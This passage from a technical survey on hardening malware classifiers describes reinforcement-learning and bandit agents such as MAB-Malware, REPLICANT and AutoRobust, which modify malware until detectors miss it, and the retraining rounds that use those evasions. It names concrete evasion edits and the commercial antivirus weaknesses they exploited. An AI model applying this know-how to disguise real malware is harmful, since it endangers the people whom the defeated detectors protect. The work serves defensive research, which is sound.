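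Suppose there are three machines:

| Machine | Record | Distribution | Mean | Chance of a higher draw than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 successes, 1 failure | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | – |
| B | 2 failures | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | 1 in 14 |
| C | Never played | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 1 in 3 |

The algorithm usually plays A, but it often tests C and occasionally tries B. Say it draws 0.58 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.73 for C, so it plays C. If the malware is still detected, C moves to Beta(1, 2) and its mean falls to 0.33. If the malware gets through and the evasion needs C's edit, C moves to Beta(2, 1) and its mean rises to 0.67. To find out which edits an evasion needs, the software removes them one at a time and checks whether the evasion still works. When an edit with randomly chosen content passes this check, the software adds that exact pair of edit and content to the row as a new machine, which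 can then be used on other malware.

Random draws also help when results are delayed. A commercial antivirus product can take minutes to scan a file, and an algorithm that always chose the edit that currently looked best would keep repeating it until the result came back. But a bandit can't represent an edit that helps only after another one.

### REPLICANT: when to ask and what to change

McFadden and colleagues designed REPLICANT for an attacker who sees only the detector's verdict, not its score, and wants to make few queries. The attacker trains the agent on a surrogate detector, built separately from different data, and then uses the agent against the real target.

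The state is the app's feature vector after the changes so far. One policy decides whether to submit the app to the detector or modify it further. If the decision is to modify, another policy picks which code fragment to add. With $H=100$ as the maximum number of steps, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}+H & \text{if the agent submits the app and it evades detection}\\-1 & \text{if the agent submits the app and the detector catches it}\\-1 & \text{if the agent modifies the app}\end{cases}$$

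An agent that makes four changes, gets caught, makes two more and then succeeds earns 100 − 4 − 1 − 2 = 93 points. Unnecessary changes and premature submissions lower the score, but always by far less than success raises it.

Early in training the detector catches nearly everything, so an agent could learn never to submit. To prevent this, the software forces a submission every tenth step. A forced submission brings no penalty or reward, even if the app evades detection. An agent that makes nine changes and waits for the forced submission ends up with −9 points, while one that submits voluntarily at the right moment gets the full reward.

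Action masking sets the probability that the agent chooses a fragment to almost zero if the fragment would add no new feature or would clash with code already in the app. If three fragments have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first would add no new feature, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The mask also prevents the agent from submitting the same app twice in a row.

REPLICANT learns by proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. After each batch of 500 episodes, it compares every action's result with what the critic had predicted. The difference is the advantage $\hat A$. If $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, the update tries to increase

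$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of it. Suppose the agent used to pick a fragment 10 percent of the time and it worked better than expected. Raising its probability to 12 percent improves the objective, but going further brings no gain until the next batch. One lucky episode therefore can't take over the policy. Training runs for 50 batches, or 25,000 episodes.

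A defender can see the classifier's scores and has no reason to save on queries, so McFadden and colleagues built a white-box variant for training defenders. It has no submission policy, because it checks the app after every change, and its reward is five times the fall in the malware score:

$$R=5\,(p_t-p_{t+1})$$

The agent now gets feedback at every step, which speeds up its training. But the formula contains no bonus for evading the detector. If the detector's threshold is 0.5, a drop in score from 0.95 to 0.55 earns 2 points even though the detector still flags the app, while the drop from 0.55 to 0.45 that evades detection earns only half a point.

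### Does learning beat random choice?

Song and colleagues tested Anderson and colleagues' software on 5,000 malicious programs, with its learning agent and with random moves, and the evasion rates were almost identical. MAB-Malware did far better, getting 74 percent of the programs past one detector and 98 percent past another. But it also used different edits, so they ran another comparison that gave every search the MAB-Malware edits. MAB-Malware's bandit clearly beat random choice, while a tree search that scored whole sequences of edits barely did.

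The advantage was smaller against commercial antivirus products. The bandit improved on random choice by 8 to 9 percent for two of three products and performed nearly the same as random choice for the third.

The REPLICANT study tested the same question on a much larger scale, using seven types of Android detector, three sets of features and two training periods. The surrogate and the target could differ in any of these, giving 7² × 3² × 2² = 1,764 pairs. McFadden and colleagues repeated each test with ten random seeds and allowed at most twenty queries per app. They tested only on malware that every detector caught before any changes, so apps that a detector already missed did not count as successful evasions.

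The random baseline ran in REPLICANT's own environment, with the same fragments and the same masking. Only its decisions about when to submit and what to add were random. The researchers also moved several published searches, including five reinforcement learning agents designed for Windows malware, into this setting:

| Search | Success, all 1,764 pairs | Success, same type of detector, features and period |
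|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 78.8% | 96.6% |
| MEME, another agent trained by proximal policy optimization | 73.2% | 89.8% |
| MAB-Malware's bandit | 71.2% | 85.6% |
| Greedy search, from Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 65.2% | 77.7% |
| AdvDroidZero, a tree search | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Three deep Q-learning agents | 56.6–59.7% | 58.4–63.9% |
| Random choice | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| EvadeDroid, which keeps random changes that lower the score | 56.6% | 69.7% |

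Learning beat random choice by 19 points across all pairs. Several of the other searches would also have looked successful without the random baseline. For example, random choice did as well as a deep Q-learning agent that evaded detection with almost 60 percent of apps.

The comparison is fair only because the searches share a capability set, since a better list of edits can make a mediocre search look good. The one exception was AdvDroidZero, which kept its own list of 662 possible changes because it performed worse with the full list. To measure the effect of the list, the researchers ran REPLICANT on both, with the same features and matching detectors. It succeeded with 76.6 percent of apps on the short list and 95.5 percent on the full one. The longer list alone added about 19 points, as much as REPLICANT gained by learning which edits to make instead of choosing them at random.

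REPLICANT, however, trained for 25,000 episodes and the three deep Q-learning agents for only 1,000 each, so shorter training may explain some of their failure. It can't explain all of it, because MEME came within six points of REPLICANT after just 6,144 individual steps.

Learning also helps more when the detector is harder to evade. Among matching detectors, the largest gap was on DRMD, which is itself trained by reinforcement learning. REPLICANT got 90.2 percent of the malware past it, compared with 16.8 percent for random choice. Learning had little room to improve on random choice when the malware was three years newer than the detector's training data, because random choice already succeeded 87.6 percent of the time. This suggests that a defender will need a learning agent most in the later rounds of retraining, when random edits have stopped working.

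### Carrying a policy to another classifier

An attacker can use a surrogate in two ways. The older method is to alter an app until it fools the surrogate, then send the finished app to the target and hope that the two detectors share a weakness. This worked for 43.3 percent of apps across the 1,764 pairs. The other is to run the trained policy against the target itself, which gave REPLICANT its 78.8 percent success rate. When surrogate and target differed in type, features and training period, the policy still succeeded 73.0 percent of the time, compared with 41.3 percent for finished apps.

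McFadden and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned to evade detectors in general, not just to exploit the quirks of one. But the comparison somewhat favors the policy, because each finished app is tried only once and the policy gets up to twenty attempts. The policy needed up to three queries on average to overtake the finished apps, so it would have done worse on the first attempt.

During testing, the target's answers only determine when REPLICANT stops. It always takes the most probable action, and a failed submission leaves the feature vector unchanged, so it adds the same fragments in the same order whichever detector it faces. This may explain much of its advantage, because a finished app stops changing as soon as it evades the surrogate, while the policy continues until the app evades the target too, adding fragments that tend to make apps look harmless.

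Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that agents from earlier rounds often failed to evade a classifier that had been retrained against them, so the researchers trained a new agent from scratch each round.

### Rare rewards, useless steps and favourite tricks

An agent that earns points only for an evasion gets very little feedback. If one random sequence in ten succeeds, nine games out of ten contain no example of what works, and successes are even rarer against a harder classifier. Rewarding the agent for lowering the classifier's score gives it more feedback, but this did not help in the earliest test. In 2017, Anderson and colleagues also trained an agent that received the difference between the original score and the current one after every move, plus 10 points for an evasion. It succeeded with 14 percent of programs, compared with 16 percent for the agent that received only verdicts.

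They suspected that the small, frequent rewards had made the agent short-sighted, but their settings make this doubtful. The detector flagged programs at a score of 0.9, so the score of a program that was still detected could have fallen by at most 0.1. Twenty moves could therefore earn at most 2 points, far less than the 10 for an evasion. The two agents also differed by only four programs in 200, which could easily be chance.

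Useless moves can also get credit. If ten moves lead to an evasion and only two of them mattered, a simple learner will make the other eight more likely too. Anderson and colleagues kept their games short partly for this reason. Song and colleagues give credit only to edits that are necessary for an evasion, and REPLICANT subtracts one point per change, which gradually discourages useless changes.

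Agents can also settle on a single trick. In early trials with longer games, Anderson and colleagues' agent sometimes added one new section after another until the detector gave in. This worked, but it left an obvious pattern that no ordinary malware would have. A defender who retrained on thousands of such files would mostly teach the classifier to spot files with too many sections. REPLICANT's training includes a small bonus for variety, the entropy of the policy:

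$$-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

This is zero if the agent always picks the same action in state $s$ and largest if it picks all actions equally often. Masking also helps, since it stops the agent from repeating a fragment that no longer adds anything.

Problems like these are widespread in the field. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, checked 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, looking for 11 common mistakes. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. About a third had at least minor errors in how they modelled the task, often because the next state depended on something missing from the current one. REPLICANT has a mild form of this error because its forced submissions and 100-step limit depend on the step count, which its state does not include.

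The most common problem, found in 71.2 percent of the papers, concerned convergence, meaning whether the agent had finished learning. This matters especially for hardening, because when an agent finds no evasions, the classifier may have none or the agent may be only half-trained.

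## From a successful evasion to the feature behind it

When an agent succeeds, the defender gets an altered program and the list of edits that produced it. That list rarely shows which feature the classifier relied on, because the agent may have made ten edits when one would have been enough, and a single edit can change several features. For example, adding a section to a Windows program changes the number of sections, the mix of byte values in the file and the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes.

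Knowing which feature an evasion exploited helps a defender decide whether to retrain on the evasion, correct the training data, or drop the feature. Retraining is possible without this knowledge, but the other two remedies are sometimes simpler.

### Shrinking the evasion

MAB-Malware tests the edits by removing them one at a time, and leaves out any that aren't necessary for the evasion. It tries to replace each necessary edit with a smaller one that changes only some of the same features. For instance, it might add a section containing a single byte instead of one full of harmless content. A set of rules then maps the remaining edits to features.

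Song and colleagues illustrate this with three unnamed edits, one unnecessary and two replaceable by smaller ones. To make the example concrete, suppose that edit 1 deletes debugging information, edit 2 renames a section, and edit 3 adds a section filled with content from a harmless program. The tests might go like this:

| Edits applied to the original malware | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
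| 1, 2 and 3 | Harmless | This is the evasion to explain |
| 2 and 3 | Harmless | Edit 1 is unnecessary |
| 1 and 3 | Malware | Edit 2 is necessary |
| 1 and 2 | Malware | Edit 3 is necessary |
| One byte added at the end of the file, and 3 | Malware | A new file hash can't replace edit 2 |
| One byte of the section name changed, and 3 | Harmless | Edit 2 worked by changing the section name |
| One byte of the section name changed, and one byte added at the end | Malware | A new file hash can't replace edit 3 |
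| One byte of the section name changed, and a new one-byte section | Harmless | Edit 3 worked by changing the number of sections |

The evasion therefore depended on the section name and the number of sections together. Neither change was enough alone.

The rules cover eight kinds of edit. For each, the software first tries adding one byte at the end of the file. If that works, the detector was relying on the file hash. Otherwise, it continues as follows:

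| Necessary edit | If a smaller edit also works | If no smaller edit works |
|---|---|---|
| Fill unused space after a section | One byte there: section hash | Content of the unused space |
| Add a section | One-byte section: number of sections. Content at the end of the file, with no new section: byte entropy | Number of sections and byte entropy together |
| Replace code with equivalent code | One byte after the code: section hash | Sequence of instructions |
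| Delete debugging information | One byte after the code: section hash | Debugging information |
| Rename a section | One byte of the name: section name | Part of the section name |
| Add content at the end of the file | – | Byte entropy |
| Erase the checksum | – | Checksum |
| Erase the certificate | – | Certificate |

Byte entropy measures how evenly the byte values are spread. It is high in compressed or encrypted data and lower in ordinary code and text.

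For an evasion with five edits, only one of them necessary, this procedure takes five removal tests and at most three replacement tests, while trying every combination of the five would take 32. However, the software stops after finding one explanation, so it can miss others. In the original example, either of two smaller edits could replace the third edit. If these were a one-byte section and extra content at the end of the file, the software would try the one-byte section first, report the number of sections, and miss that byte entropy would have worked too. If two edits in the list would each have been enough alone, the software drops the first because the second still works, so the explanation omits the first.

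### What the evasions depended on

Song and colleagues analysed evasions of two research detectors and three unnamed commercial antivirus products. One research detector, EMBER, uses decision trees to classify a program from 2,350 numbers. The other, MalConv, is a neural network that reads the file's raw bytes. For both, the most important edit was adding harmless content at the end of the file, and edits that changed only a few bytes had almost no effect. Under the rules, byte entropy explains this.

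Adding a one-byte section played a large part in evading all three commercial products, which suggests that they use the number of sections. The first product was also vulnerable to one extra byte after the program's code, which changes the hash of the code section. The second often missed malware after one byte of a section name changed. Adding large amounts of harmless content helped against the second and third products but hardly against the first. Song and colleagues infer that the first relies mainly on signatures, fixed patterns that identify known malware, while the other two also use machine learning.

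In the tests on 1,000 programs, changing one byte got 33 programs past the first product, 32 past the second and 3 past the third. A change that small probably broke an exact match with a signature. Retraining a classifier wouldn't fix this, so defenders benefit from separating these cases from evasions that exploit a learned feature.

The finding about byte entropy is less precise than it sounds. Adding content from a harmless program also adds text strings and makes the file larger, and EMBER uses both kinds of feature. MalConv doesn't calculate entropy as a separate input, and may have recognised byte patterns that are common in harmless files. The rules are limited to a list of ten features, which Song and colleagues drew up partly by guessing what commercial products might use. In an earlier version of the paper, they called this feature "data distribution", which is vaguer but probably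 more accurate. Adding the same harmless bytes in random order could help narrow down the cause, because it would keep the frequency of each byte value but destroy the strings and patterns.

Song and colleagues also suggest why products with millions of users might depend on such simple features. Simple rules are fast and can keep false alarms low. For example, the makers of the antivirus product Cylance had exempted certain families of programs, including an online game, to avoid false alarms, and other researchers exploited this exemption. Companies may also care more about current malware than about attacks nobody is using yet, or expect to catch malware by its behaviour when it runs. In a small test, the second product's behaviour detector missed all 30 altered ransomware programs, and they encrypted the files, though the product's online version caught them all.

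### Asking the classifier for its reasons

AutoRobust looks for important features before the evasion succeeds. Its explanation tool comes from Pevný, Lisý and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data*, and searches for the smallest part of a report that would get the same classification as the whole. If $N$ is the set of entries in the report and $v(S)$ is the classifier's confidence when it sees only the entries in $S$, the tool tries to solve

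$$\min_{S\subseteq N}|S|\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(S)\ge\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold such as 90 percent of the confidence on the full report. In one of their examples, a classifier identifies devices from a scan of a home network. The manufacturer's name, "Sonos, Inc.", could be enough for it to recognise an audio device, so the explanation would leave out everything else in the scan.

Checking every subset would take far too long, so the tool first ranks the entries. One ranking method hides random parts of the report many times and compares the average confidence with and without each entry. The tool then adds entries from the top of the ranking until the confidence reaches the threshold, and removes any unnecessary ones. It can do this one level of the report at a time, discarding whole branches before testing individual entries. On sandbox reports averaging about 99,000 nodes,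 the fastest version took 38 seconds per report and returned between one and two entries on average. When Pevný and colleagues planted known reasons in artificial data, the best versions returned fewer than 0.1 unnecessary entries per explanation.

One of AutoRobust's actions replaces only the entries that this tool returns, if the rules permit it. This saves the agent from searching through a thousand entries for one that matters. But other entries may also be enough to trigger detection on their own. Suppose a report contains three suspicious file names, each enough for a verdict of "malware". The tool returns one of them, and renaming that file doesn't change the verdict because the other two remain. The agent has to rename all three to evade detection. MAB-Malware's procedure would list all three changes because it looks for the smallest set of changes that reverses the verdict, while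 the explanation tool looks for the smallest part of the report that preserves it.

The explanation tool has two other weaknesses. Pevný and colleagues point out that it can't find entries whose addition would change the verdict, because it only examines what is already in the report. The tool also tests the classifier on fragments that no sandbox would produce. The classifier fills in missing parts with values it learned in training, so an explanation may partly reflect how the classifier handles missing data.

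### How the explanations changed over 15 rounds

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues collected explanations in every round of retraining and calculated the share that came from each part of the report. Files made up a disproportionate share at first. Their share later fell, while registry keys and resolved APIs (the system functions the program looked up) became more common and stayed important. The share of executed commands also rose steadily, which surprised the researchers. Mutexes and services remained rare throughout, as one would expect, because most reports contain few of them.

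They also retrained a version of the classifier that identifies a malicious program's family. The pattern was similar, except that resolved APIs became the most common explanation. They expected this because resolved APIs are the only category in which the agent can't replace entries. Once file names stop being reliable, retraining favors information that the agent has to leave in place.

That explanation doesn't cover registry keys, which also became more important even though the agent can replace them. It partly covers commands, since the agent can only update them to match changes elsewhere, which leaves most of the text intact. Part of the rise may also come from the shares adding up to 100 percent, so that if files account for less, other categories must account for more. Because a new agent attacks the classifier in every round, some of the change may also reflect what that agent did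 to the reports.

The classifier also may not have learned to recognise malicious behaviour. All 17,600 malicious programs in the study came from three families, Virlock, Vobfus and Shipup, chosen because they show their malicious behaviour even without an internet connection. A list of system functions could identify those families without revealing much about malware in general. Since the agent can't replace the functions, we can't tell from its attacks whether the classifier has learned to recognise malicious behaviour or only these three families.

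### What a changed verdict proves

Each successful evasion is a counterfactual test, a comparison between an input and a version of it that differs in a known way. Let $z$ be a malicious program, $\mathbf{T}$ a sequence of permitted edits, $\phi$ the step from a program to its features and $f$ the classifier's verdict. The edited program $\mathbf{T}(z)$ is still malware, but

$$f(\phi(\mathbf{T}(z)))\ne f(\phi(z))$$

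If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, a successful evasion proves that its verdict on this program depends on at least one of the features the edits changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because nothing else about the program varied. Removing edits that the evasion doesn't need narrows down which features matter.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues see this as a way to automate work that used to require an expert. The defender specifies which edits leave a program essentially the same, and the agent searches for those that change the classifier's verdict, so an expert doesn't have to review every suspicious feature. Expert judgement is still needed to decide which edits to permit. If a permitted edit makes a program harmless, the changed verdict may be correct.

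They also describe the method as finding spurious correlations, but the test shows only that a feature is brittle and that the classifier uses it, not that the feature is irrelevant to what makes a program malicious. Suppose a detector recognises an app by the web address to which it sends stolen passwords. Encrypting the address inside the app might evade the detector, even though sending passwords there is what makes the app malicious. The test would give the same result if the detector had relied on a meaningless file name. Someone has to know what a feature does in the program to tell whether it is spurious.

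A single evasion may also exploit a blind spot of one trained network, like the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found. Trying the altered program on other detectors helps to rule this out. Over 80 percent of the evasions that Song and colleagues built for either EMBER or MalConv also fooled the other. EMBER uses decision trees on calculated features and MalConv is a neural network that reads bytes, so a quirk of one network is unlikely to explain the overlap. But fewer than 7 percent carried over between these two detectors and the commercial products.

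An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. Renaming a file might lower the malware score from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the verdict, which would mean that the classifier uses the name but also has other evidence. Even if the score doesn't change for one program, it may change for another. To find out how much a classifier relies on file names in general, a defender should therefore rename files in many programs and measure the change in score, not just count evasions.

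### Finding shortcuts without an attacker

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by examining a classifier or its training data directly. Perasso and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. It starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, here an empty file, and gradually changes it into the real file $x$. Along the way, it measures how strongly the classifier's score $F$ responds to each part $i$:

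$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Perasso and colleagues averaged the gradient at 50 points along this path, squared the values, added them up for each region of the file and divided by the total. They found that both detectors, MalConv and a network called BBDNN, gave a lot of weight to unused padding in harmless files. The old DOS header accounted for 2 to 7 percent of the total, depending on the detector and the kind of file. Because of the squaring, a few bytes with very large values can dominate these percentages.

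For content added after the last section, the figure was zero in both detectors. Yet Song and colleagues had found that adding content there was the main way to evade MalConv. The two studies used different trained copies of the network, but a simpler explanation is that MalConv reads only the first megabyte of a file. Most of the files in the study by Perasso and colleagues were longer, so their last bytes never reached the network. BBDNN reads only the first 100 kilobytes. Integrated gradients also measure the importance of what is already in a file, whereas an attack tests the effect of adding to it.

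Unlike an agent that only disguises malware, the padding result covers harmless files too, and it needs no list of permitted edits. But it doesn't show that changing the padding would reverse a verdict. A defender could check this by changing the padding and classifying the file again.

Mohammed and Zhang found the artifacts in their malware classifier differently, by training a small decision tree to imitate its verdicts and looking at which features the tree used. They repeated this five times for each mixture of training data. When all the harmless programs were unpacked and all the malware was packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text "QQSV". The bytes of four routine machine instructions happen to spell those letters. The text appeared in 3,018 of 4,396 harmless programs but in fewer than 400 of 4,396 malicious ones, because packing had hidden the instructions in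 the malware.

As they replaced unpacked harmless programs with packed ones, the most important features became byte patterns from digital certificates, which identify a program's publisher. Those patterns stayed important even when every program was packed, so the classifier still relied on a shortcut after balancing the data had removed the first one. A decision tree that imitates a classifier may use a feature that only correlates with the one the classifier uses, so this finding would also need a counterfactual test. An agent that can add bytes to a file could run that test by adding the certificate patterns to malware and checking whether it then evades the classifier.

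One can also start with the data and look for features that a classifier might use as shortcuts. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) examined the compile timestamp, the build date recorded in a Windows program, using EMBER2024, a collection of about 2.9 million such programs, half of them malicious. They compared each timestamp with the date someone first submitted the program to VirusTotal, an online scanning service. The median gap was 203.5 days for harmless programs and 3,157.3 days, or more than eight years, for malware.

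They then counted timestamps that were obviously wrong, for example because they were zero, lay before 1995, came more than a day after the program's first appearance or occurred in at least 1,000 programs:

| | Harmless programs | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24.2% | 45.4% |
| Later test data | 32.6% | 47.9% |

A classifier that labeled a program malware if it had such a timestamp, and harmless otherwise, would be right about 61 percent of the time on the training data and 58 percent on the test data. The timestamp is a weak clue but useful in combination with others, and an attacker can change it by writing a different date. It is less clear whether the clue is also spurious. Some malware authors falsify the date to mislead investigators, which is at least evidence of an intent to deceive. But ordinary software can have strange dates too, for instance when developers set the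 timestamp to a constant so that rebuilding a program always gives an identical file.

Deleting the timestamp from the data might not remove the clue. Raff and Kapoor trained a model to recognise obviously wrong timestamps without access to the timestamp field. Given one program with a wrong timestamp and one without, it ranked them correctly 99.4 percent of the time. This is partly unsurprising, because one of the remaining features was the difference between the timestamp and the date of the program's digital signature. But the model also used features such as the size of the debugging directory and the version of the linker, the tool that assembles the finished program, and a malware classifier could do the same.

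Raff and Kapoor didn't test whether malware detectors rely on the timestamp, but the training data allow a first check. *UNMASK* looks for examples in which a suspicious cue is present but the label contradicts it, and the training data include 282,924 harmless programs with obviously wrong timestamps. If a detector raises more false alarms on these than on other harmless programs, it may be using the timestamp or something related to it. Changing only the date in each program and classifying it again would then show whether the timestamp itself matters. MAB-Malware could not have tested this, because none of its edits changes the timestamp. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for shortcuts in another kind of security data, encrypted network traffic.

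An agent that edits malware can't find every shortcut a classifier uses. When Pevný and colleagues trained a classifier on sandbox reports, their explanation tool often returned a single entry, the time at which the sandbox had started the analysis. The malicious and harmless programs in the data came from different periods, so the date alone separated them. A malware author doesn't set the sandbox's clock, so a list of permitted edits to the program would leave that entry out. Pevný and colleagues standardised all the time fields in the reports and retrained the classifier, after which its explanations made sense.

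## Retraining on the evasions, round by round

Pevný and colleagues repaired their classifier by correcting one kind of field in the data. This works when the defender knows which feature is at fault and can do without it. But an agent often exposes many features at once, and some of them carry real information about malware, so the usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on the evasions.

### The loop

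One round of AutoRobust, as Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran it, goes like this:

1. Train a new agent against the current classifier. The agent edits one malicious report until it evades detection or the edit budget runs out, then starts on another, up to a fixed total number of edits.
2. Label every altered report "malware". The permitted edits leave the program's behaviour intact, so nobody has to check each label.
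3. Add these reports to the altered reports from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the classifier for one epoch on a mixture of clean and altered reports.
5. Discard the agent and return to step 1.

After the last round, the researchers train one more agent, using reports that neither the classifier nor any earlier agent has seen. They present this agent's success rate as their result.

AutoRobust stores altered reports even when the agent runs out of edits without evading detection. McFadden and colleagues keep only successful evasions, but collect them throughout the agent's training, including early on, when the agent is still unskilled. A fully trained agent tends to repeat the same edits, so including earlier evasions gives the classifier more versions of each malicious app.

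Training a new agent every round takes a lot of compute, but an old agent's failure to evade the retrained classifier is weak evidence of robustness. The old agent learned to exploit weaknesses that the retraining has repaired, while a new one can combine the same permitted edits differently. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also warn against testing the retrained classifier on evasions held back from the same round. The same agent produced those evasions and the training examples, so the classifier may detect that agent's usual edits and still be vulnerable to another's.

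Both groups stop after 15 rounds. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) instead retrain until the attack produces nothing new. This took 5 to 20 rounds in their experiments on spam and handwritten digits.

### What happens to the feature

After retraining, file names have less influence on the classifier's verdict. The names still appear in the reports it reads, because retraining doesn't remove features from the input.

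The earlier invented example shows how this happens. Suspicious file names occur in 90 percent of malware and 10 percent of harmless programs. Suppose the defender adds $k$ altered copies of every malicious program to the training data, all with ordinary file names. The share of malware with a suspicious name then falls to $0.9/(1+k)$:

| Altered copies per malicious program | Malware with a suspicious name | A suspicious name is likelier in malware by a factor of | An ordinary name is likelier in harmless programs by a factor of |
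|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 45% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22.5% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Before retraining, an attacker can turn strong evidence of malware into equally strong evidence of a harmless program by renaming a file. After retraining with one altered copy per program, an ordinary name is only weak evidence of harmlessness, so the rest of the report can outweigh it more easily. With eight copies, the classifier gets no information from file names. With seventeen, a suspicious name makes a program look slightly more harmless. The defender can avoid this reversal by drawing the new names from harmless programs in their usual proportions.

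Real classifiers combine features in more complicated ways, but retraining has a similar effect on them. The altered copies keep their other malicious traits, so the classifier has to use those traits to label the copies correctly.

Deleting the file names would produce the eight-copy result immediately, but it would also discard any information they carry about undisguised malware. Retraining can leave some of that information in use.

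*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested both approaches on SL2013, a detector of malicious PDF files. SL2013 used 6,087 features, each recording whether a particular kind of object appeared at a particular place in the document's structure. Eight of these were conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the malware.

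A classifier trained on only those eight features resisted every attack by EvadeML, a program that evolves evasive PDFs through random edits and selection. But it was too inaccurate for practical use, missing 11 percent of malicious files at a threshold that flagged 4 percent of harmless ones. When Tong and colleagues kept all 6,087 features and retrained on EvadeML's evasions for ten rounds, the attack's failure rate on test files rose from 16 to 96 percent. The retrained classifier was about as accurate as the original on unaltered files.

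Relying only on features that seem impossible to change is also risky, because that judgement may be wrong. Tong and colleagues built an attack that hid such features, called conserved features, from the software of another PDF detector. The attack always evaded a classifier that used only conserved features. A classifier that kept all its features, and was trained against simulated attacks on them, still caught 98 percent of the altered files.

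Another option is to make features coarser. The same detector first described each file by 135 numbers, including counts of certain keywords, and EvadeML got 98 percent of the test files past it. Tong and colleagues then replaced each number with a record of whether it was zero. EvadeML got no files past the new version, even though it hadn't been retrained on evasions. The new version was still vulnerable to other attacks.

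### Why the defender keeps old evasions

Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason to keep every evasion. Let $\ell(x)$ be the classifier's loss on program $x$, and let $N(x)$ be the stored evasions made from it. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the version of $x$ that the attack produces against the final classifier. If the attack finds nothing new, $\mathcal{O}(x)$ is already in the training data for every malicious program. Since a loss is never negative,

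$$\sum_{\text{harmless } x}\ell(x)+\sum_{\text{malware } x}\ell(\mathcal{O}(x))\;\le\;\sum_{\text{harmless } x}\ell(x)+\sum_{\text{malware } x}\Big(\ell(x)+\sum_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(x')\Big)$$

The left side is the loss under attack, and the right side is the loss that training minimises. Both sides omit the same penalty on the classifier's parameters. A low training loss therefore guarantees a low loss under attack. Deleting an old evasion breaks this guarantee, because the attack may return to it and the training loss won't include the damage. Li and colleagues note that giving evasions less weight, for instance to keep the original balance between malware and harmless programs, also breaks the guarantee.

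The guarantee covers only the training programs. It also assumes that the attack is deterministic, whereas a reinforcement learning agent may find a different evasion after another training run. For AutoRobust and REPLICANT, the inequality is therefore a good reason to keep old evasions, but it doesn't prove the final classifier is robust.

The practical reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Suppose the first round teaches a classifier to ignore file names, and the second round trains it only on clean reports and evasions that add mutexes. File names still predict the label in the clean reports, so the classifier can start relying on them again. A third agent then rediscovers the first agent's evasion, which has to be trained away again.

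*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies forgetting in models that face one new attack after another. It uses replay, which means training on earlier attacks alongside the new one. A penalty added to the training loss also reduced forgetting to some extent.

Forgetting can also lower accuracy on clean data. When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened the version of their classifier that identifies malware families, some rounds went badly, and accuracy on clean reports dropped in those rounds too. They blame this partly on forgetting and partly on the ratio of clean to altered reports. Changing the ratio greatly reduced the problem, but their listed settings don't include the ratio they used.

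A hardened classifier can also lose its robustness during ordinary updates. McFadden and colleagues updated hardened Android malware detectors every month with 400 recent apps to keep up with changes in real software. They tested the detectors with agents from the original training period, which had full access to the classifier while they trained. On average, these agents succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against detectors without updates and 19.4 percent of the time against detectors updated monthly on unaltered apps. The rate was 0.6 percent when each update also included evasions from one round of attacks on that month's malware. Newly trained agents might have done better against all three versions.

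### How much altered data to use

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested different mixtures of clean and altered pictures in the 32-picture batches used to train an image classifier. With no altered pictures in the batch, the classifier got 28 to 32 percent of altered test pictures right, depending on the strength of the attack. With four, it got 66 to 72 percent right. Larger shares helped further but lowered accuracy on clean pictures somewhat, and going beyond half brought no significant gain. The same kind of attack produced the altered training and test pictures, so the best mixture could be different against other attacks.

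In malware detection, the agent alters only malicious programs, so every round increases the proportion of malware in the training data. This can make the classifier more likely to flag a program as malware. Because benign programs are never altered, any trace of the editing process also predicts the label "malware".

In 2018, Anderson and colleagues noticed that the software library they used to alter Windows programs left unusual section names, such as ".l1" and ".l2". A classifier retrained on the altered files could learn to detect the library instead of malware, which would replace one shortcut with another.

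AutoRobust could have a similar problem, because its file paths made of random English words are probably rare in harmless reports. A classifier that learned to flag such paths would stop an agent that used them, but the next agent could copy names from harmless reports, which is another reason to repeat the attack with new agents. The defender could also make the same edits to harmless programs and keep the label "harmless", so that traces of editing no longer predict the label.

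### What AutoRobust achieved

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested AutoRobust on 26,200 Windows programs. Of these, 8,600 were harmless programs dating from 2012 to 2020, taken from Chocolatey, a community-maintained collection of software packages. The other 17,600 were malware from the three families already mentioned, taken from a VirusTotal collection covering 2017 to 2020. The researchers ran every program on a Windows 7 virtual machine. Because some malware behaves differently when it detects a sandbox, they filled the machine with documents to resemble an ordinary office computer and removed signs that it was virtual.

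They hardened both versions of the antivirus classifier, the one that detects malware and the one that identifies its family. After 15 rounds, the success rates of newly trained agents had changed as follows:

| Classifier | Edits allowed per report | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
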